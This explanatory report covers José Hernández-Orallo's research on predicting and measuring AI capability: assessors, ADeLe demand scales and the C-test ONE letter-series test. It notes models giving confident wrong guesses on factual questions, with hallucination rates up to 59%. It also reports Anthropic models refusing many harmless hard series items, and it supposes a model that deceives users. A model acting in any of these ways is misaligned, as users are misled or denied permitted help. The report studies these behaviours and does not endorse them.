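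The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 86%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. The drop still matters to a company that runs the same simple step thousands of times a day. Other models did far worse, and for the weakest, the gap between what it could do at least once and what it could do every time was 80 percentage points.

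Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so these percentages understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and the 2024 study had no pictures. On easy questions in plain text, today's best models are therefore far more dependable than GPT-4 was. But there is still no level of difficulty at which models never make errors. The mismatch with human difficulty is also starker in one way, because AI has meanwhile contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

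Avoidance has changed less uniformly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues used the same ratio in 2024. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The next version of OpenAI's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

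The table shows three of these rates as approximate numbers of answers per 100 questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Avoided | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 37 | 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

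Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* quotes Hernández-Orallo's 2024 remark about models that answer almost everything: "that means more correct, but also more incorrect." His remark fits the three rows well. But Argon is far more capable than any model in the *Nature* study, and it declines nearly every question it can't answer. Larger and better-trained models therefore don't have to guess, and scaling doesn't always produce the trade-off that Zhou and colleagues described.

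They had written that the pattern might come from what developers were aiming for, since benchmarks reward correct answers and human feedback had usually penalised hedging. The incentives still favour answering over hedging, though less than before. The overall index published by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these factual questions a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%.

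The title's claim that models "become less reliable" is therefore too general for 2026. Models still make errors on easy items, but much less often. Rewording a prompt still affects their performance, and whether a model declines questions it can't answer depends on its developer. Neither of the newer tests repeats the experiment on human checkers, so that finding is harder to update. There is little reason to expect that people have become better at checking, because the answers they check are now more difficult.

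### Predictable AI

Failures of this kind led Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues to propose a research field devoted to anticipating how AI systems will behave. They described it in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which they first circulated in 2023 and later published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The field would predict whether outputs will be valid, meaning both correct and safe. They want such predictions for whole "ecosystems" of AI systems and their users, and for future systems as well as present ones.

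A user wants to know whether a model will get a particular request right. Before a hospital buys a system, it wants to know which patients the system will misjudge. A regulator may need forecasts about models that nobody has built yet.

The proposal puts predictability ahead of performance. If one system gets 90 cases in 100 right, but nobody can tell which ten are wrong, it may be less useful than one that gets only 80 right but whose operator knows in advance which 20 it will fail and gives those to a person. Which system is better depends on how much harm an undetected error does. The second is better for medical diagnosis, but the first is better for suggesting titles for a talk, because a bad suggestion does no harm. A system that fails at everything is also predictable, as the early models were at addition, so predictability is only worth having if the system is also useful.

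The argument rests on Hernández-Orallo's view of trust. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen), he defines trust as meeting expectations, which requires a person to have a good model of where the machine will succeed. He doesn't think users can build such a model by themselves, since someone who could always tell when the system was wrong would often know enough to have little use for it. He would rather people trusted AI too little than too much.

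### Assessors

In *Training on the Test Set*, a 2022 paper with Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, he proposed instead that every AI system in use should come with an assessor, a separate model trained to predict when the system will succeed. The assessor learns from the thousands of individual test results that evaluators normally reduce to an average.

To build an assessor for a language model, a developer runs the model on a large set of questions with known answers and records a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. The developer then converts each question into numbers that capture some of its content and wording, and trains a standard statistical model to predict the 1s and 0s from those numbers. Given a new question, the assessor returns the probability that the language model will succeed. It needs only the question, so it can warn of a likely failure before the language model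 produces any output. This is a large advantage when the model would otherwise reason for minutes towards a wrong answer or, as an agent, take an irreversible action.

The operator sets a threshold and rejects any query whose predicted chance of success falls below it. Suppose a model would answer 700 of 1,000 queries correctly. If the assessor accepts 600 of them and the model gets 540 of those right, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the 400 rejected queries include 160 that the model would have answered correctly. A stricter threshold would make the accepted answers more reliable but reject more queries that the model would have got right. If the assessor rejected queries at random, accuracy would stay at 70% however many it rejected.

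PredictaBoard (2025), a benchmark from Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues, measures this trade-off by scoring a language model and an assessor as a pair. The tester sets the highest error rate they will tolerate, and the pair does well if it stays below that rate while rejecting few queries. A pair can therefore improve through a better assessor or through a language model whose failures are easier to predict. Unlike on an ordinary leaderboard, a model with a lower average score can beat one with a higher average. The group tested the benchmark with simple assessors and left it open for others to submit better ones.

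Assessors predict poorly on unfamiliar tasks. An assessor trained on additions may correctly learn that the model tends to fail when there are many carries, but this doesn't help it predict failures on anagrams. One trained on a mixed set of exam questions may learn that the model fails long questions about chemistry. If the model fails them because they take many steps of reasoning, the assessor won't predict its failure on a short legal question that takes just as many. Like the Perl program on IQ tests, the assessor relies on a shortcut that works only when new questions resemble the old ones. This matters because users constantly give models tasks that no benchmark contains. The group's later method, ADeLe, tries to avoid the problem by basing predictions on what each item demands, as measurement layouts do, instead of on its wording.

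An assessor also applies to only one version of one model. When a developer releases a new version, someone has to collect new results and retrain the assessor.

### Letters, panels and regulation

Hernández-Orallo had also taken part in red-teaming GPT-4, deliberately looking for ways to make it fail or do harm. In 2023 he signed two open letters about the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute's letter in March asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

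In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo sees the existential risk less in machines getting out of control than in people disagreeing about whether to remain as they are, whether to create other kinds of minds and whether to give those minds rights. He thinks that machines can in principle do anything computable, so it is up to people to decide whether to build something far beyond human ability. He also worries that people who let machines think for them will lose the ability to think for themselves, just as relying on cars has weakened their bodies.

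He has since supported the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and suggested improvements to it. He also co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a 2026 paper in *Science* led by the EU's AI Office. Proportionality is a principle of EU law that a measure should impose no more burden than its aim requires. For evaluations, this raises the question of how much testing a given risk justifies.

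In July 2026 UPV announced in *European AI Law* (2026) that Hernández-Orallo would join the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Its 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and can alert the office to systemic risks, which could affect whole societies or economies. Hernández-Orallo said he wanted to move the panel's work towards anticipating the risks of frontier systems and "future superintelligence". This applies the aim of Predictable AI to policy, but it is difficult because an assessor is trained on past results and a new kind of system has none.

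When he received the Aritmel prize in November 2026, he called for international regulation. He told VRAIN that the opportunities of AI outweigh the risks "if we do things right", but that governments can't wait for something serious to happen before reacting. He said that the security problems already visible in computing could spread to biology. He wanted reasonable rules that would not limit growth, a milder demand than the halt he had signed up to three years earlier. He praised the EU's lead in regulation but thought it would not be enough without agreements between the major powers, because competition can lead countries to neglect safety. He urged the public to demand such agreements from their representatives.

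## Scales meant to outlast the systems they measure, 2025 to 2026

The Cambridge group's measurement layouts need experts to annotate every item by hand, and assessors that learn from the wording of questions predict badly on unfamiliar tasks. In March 2025 Hernández-Orallo and 25 colleagues circulated a method intended to solve both problems, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. The method, described in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026), uses a language model to rate how much of each ability an item demands. The team fixed the scales in advance, so ratings should still hold when new models and benchmarks arrive. The team calls its collection of rated items ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

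### Eighteen rubrics

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spotting relevant information and working out what other people think. The researchers started from Hernández-Orallo's earlier list of fourteen capabilities, dropped those that a text-only model cannot show, such as hearing, and split some of the rest. Five more rubrics cover knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences.

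The remaining two, atypicality and volume, measure what makes an item harder without demanding more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, where a model might have memorised it. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, according to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ten easy additions marked as a single item have more volume than one addition but need no better arithmetic. The researchers also record the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

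A classic test from child psychology shows how the ratings separate abilities. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. This item could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers tied the levels to people so that a 4 on one scale would be comparable with a 4 on another. About one person in 10^(level − 1) should be able to solve an item, so nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They used this as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics and did not check it by giving the items to people. They also make the strong assumption, based on this unchecked rule, that the levels form a ratio scale, like length, on which level 4 is twice level 2.

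GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the authors rated 50 items for each rubric, three people to an item, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the settled ratings. Before the meeting, the five had averaged 0.83 among themselves. DeepSeek-V3, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.83 against the settled ratings, so the method does not depend on a model that OpenAI might withdraw.

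The main weakness of this check is that all five raters co-wrote the paper, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently. Some items were also beyond the raters' knowledge, so both their difficulty ratings and the AI annotator's are uncertain at the top of the scales.

### Ability profiles

The researchers ran 15 models on the items and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a hard chemistry question because of the logic it requires. To limit the effect of other demands, the point for level 3 of natural-science knowledge, for example, uses only items that demand level 3 of that knowledge and no more than level 3 of anything else. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which its fitted curve crosses one half, and its profile consists of its 18 abilities.

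Llama-3.1-405B, for example, solved 62% of the 3,785 items selected for natural-science knowledge, and its measured ability was 4.3. Adding more of the hardest items would lower that percentage but not the measured ability, which also doesn't depend on the results of the other 14 models.

The choice of items still has some influence. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection step depends on how demands happen to occur together in the collection. The curves also assume that every model fails completely at an imaginary level 20, and that single point carries half the weight in the fit. The assumption matters little for a weak model whose curve falls within the measured levels, but a strong model still succeeds fairly often at level 5, and any ability above 5 is an extrapolation.

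This is a serious problem for a scale meant to last. The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, solved 84.3% of the items. Today's models are much stronger, so the assumed point would largely determine their estimated abilities. Zhou and colleagues admit that the scales have very few good items at the top and need higher levels. Adding levels 6 and 7 should leave the older models' estimated abilities roughly unchanged, because those models would fail nearly all the new items, and the curves are already fitted on that assumption.

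Within the measured range, the profiles show differences that an average score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and quantities, as expected, but also on identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, even when the models were small.

The profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one. Its ability levels were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in forming new concepts. The table gives its results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning.

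| Benchmark | Score | What the items demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantities, 1 for logic, 0 for new concepts |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar |
| GPQA (science questions) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4 on the reasoning scales, sometimes 5 |

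GSM8K is far below the model's abilities, so lowering the model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would barely change its score, but lowering it to 1 would cut the score drastically. The hard olympiad problems are close to the model's limits on several scales. If an item made three independent demands and the model met each half the time, it would solve the item only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. The real calculation is less simple, but this example shows how a modest rise in demands can cause a large drop in the score. People who argue over whether such a model "can reason" may therefore just be citing tests with different levels of demand.

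### What the benchmarks measure

The same ratings can test a benchmark's construct validity. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' demands for that ability average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. They call it specific if the average demand is below 2 for every ability it is not meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific.

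MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its items vary mainly in how much text a model has to search for the relevant facts. In a post urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compares the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with those they are sensitive to. The overlap was highest for SciBench, a set of science problems, at 40%. For nine benchmarks, including the American law school admission test, it was zero.

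These figures are less damning than they sound. A test whose items all require level 3 logical reasoning would fail the sensitivity criterion because its demands don't vary. It would be poor at finding the limit of a model's logical reasoning, but passing it would still require some. The researchers also chose the thresholds themselves and decided how to translate each benchmark's claims into their 18 terms. The finding that one average score mixes several abilities does not depend on the exact thresholds.

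### Predicting new items

The researchers trained an assessor to predict each model's results, using only the 18 demand levels and the guessing figure for each item. They compared them with two assessors that use the question's text, a fine-tuned LLaMA model and a simpler system that averages numerical representations of the words' meanings.

The demand-based assessor had an AUROC of about 0.84 on new items from tasks it had seen, about the same as the LLaMA assessor. It scored 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, against 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.74 for the word-based system. When whole benchmarks were left out, it fell to 0.75, but the other two fell much further. Its probabilities were also more accurate. They were off by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, compared with 4 points for LLaMA, and by only 4 points on unseen benchmarks.

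The advantage over a good text-based predictor is slight on unseen tasks and grows as the material becomes less familiar. An AUROC of 0.75 means that a random failure gets a higher predicted chance of success than a random success about a quarter of the time. The predictions are useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but they are far from a guarantee. The researchers also removed items on which two AI graders disagreed, and real users will ask many questions of that kind.

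In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues kept only six of the 19 measures, including the guessing figure, and usually lost just 0.01 to 0.03 of AUROC. The experts' choice of 18 dimensions is therefore hard to justify by prediction alone, and another list might predict as well. The argument for keeping all 18 is that they explain failures more fully. Every item is text, so the items do not cover navigation, images or robotics.

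### Simpler measures

ADeLe has competitors that are easier to explain. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The OECD rates AI systems on a set of ability scales designed for policymakers.

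The ADeLe Team objects that METR's time horizon is close to ADeLe's volume scale and that one dimension can neither explain nor predict much. The supplement partly supports this, since volume ranked only eighth of the 19 measures in its contribution to predictions. But METR timed people on actual tasks, while ADeLe's volume is an AI model's estimate. A four-hour task is also easier to picture than level 4 of metacognition. The team grants that this simplicity helped make METR's paper arguably the most influential in AI evaluation in 2025.

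Epoch's index uses item response theory, so its scale can shift as models and benchmarks are added. That may not matter much to someone ranking this month's models, and one number is more convenient than 18. But a hospital can't use the index to predict which questions a model will get wrong. The OECD bases its levels on expert judgement rather than directly on test results. The ADeLe Team considers this less robust but accepts that the levels are simpler and can complement its own profiles, especially for policymakers. The measures serve different purposes, and ADeLe's clearest advantage is in predicting results on individual items.

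The comparison with METR would be fairer if ADeLe's levels were grounded in human results to the same degree. Calibrating them would require giving items to large and varied samples of people and checking that the share who succeed falls about tenfold with each level on every scale. Zhou and colleagues leave this to future work.

They also want rubrics for propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A model may be able to deceive a user but rarely do it, or do it only when its instructions conflict. Such a scale would rate how strongly a situation encourages the behaviour. It would need a different kind of curve, because more ability never lowers a test score, but a model can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

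### C-test ONE

ADeLe's levels still depend on what people find hard, and nobody can say what share of people would solve a problem that no one has solved. In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo introduced C-test ONE, a test for this situation that returns to his letter series of the 1990s. The original C-test measured difficulty by the shortest program in a tiny programming language. The new test replaces that language with a language model, and the programs are hints in ordinary words.

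A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of one, a probability. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the cost of a hint is the sum over its tokens. Common words that fit what came before are cheap. The difficulty of a series is

difficulty = min { cost of hint in bits + log₂ (tokens used) }

where the minimum is over all hints that let the reference model continue the series correctly. If the cheapest successful hint cost 20 bits and the model used 1,024 tokens to reach the answer, the difficulty would be 20 + 10 = 30 bits. This is Levin's Kt again, with the shown part of the series taken as given. A series that the model can continue unaided needs no hint, so only the logarithm remains.

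One item alternates Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The thirteen terms given include the tastes sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next term is umami, the fifth taste. Without a hint, the reference model, Qwen3-14B, went back to "sweet", and the hint "basic tastes" did not help. The hint "5 basic tastes" worked after 1,184 tokens. The hint contributes 31.6 bits and the tokens 10.2, giving a difficulty of 41.8 bits. This is an upper limit, because the search tries only some of the possible hints.

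A weak examiner can set questions for a stronger examinee because it starts from the answer, much as anyone can multiply two large primes and ask someone else for the factors. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, wrote 151 rules for series, and 107 of them reliably produced the same series when the model ran them again. Of those, 71 met the old requirement that no rule of similar complexity continues the series differently. The certified items are the 51 of these that Qwen3-14B could continue correctly with some hint.

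Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve models. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, so the measure orders the items well. Without the tokens, the cost of the hint still gave −0.78, and the length in characters of the cheapest full description gave −0.70. The test also ranked models much as Epoch's index does, with a correlation of 0.76 across the ten models that appear in both. His group criticises population-dependent indices of this kind, so it is a little odd that he checked a new scale against one, but no better comparison was available.

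He also tested the old objection that results depend on the choice of reference machine. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, as the reference, the tested models' abilities were about 1.46 times as high in bits, but their order hardly changed. A third model from another developer also gave nearly the same ranking. The bit is therefore not yet a universal unit, though the choice of machine seems to matter less for comparing models than critics of program length might have feared. Using a model as the reference somewhat favours that model, so he excluded all three from the main comparison.

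Hernández-Orallo's boldest claim is that the top of the scale leaves room to measure models beyond today's frontier. The fitted success curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. But that range contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts at them right. It solved two of the ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The test can clearly produce items that strong models usually fail, but the position of the 190-bit boundary is uncertain. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

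Some results include answers from a model other than the one named. Anthropic's models refused many of the hardest series, perhaps because the strange strings looked like attempts to bypass their safety filters. Hernández-Orallo so used versions that pass refused questions to another model, which probably supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

The items are in English and lean towards Western culture, and all of them are series. The Perl program that passed IQ tests showed that a specialised system's score on a test of series can be badly misleading. Hand-written rules would not solve many items about Michelin stars or tastes, but the code for generating items is public, so a developer could train a model on any number of series. New items would prevent the model from memorising the answers, but it could still become good at series and little else.
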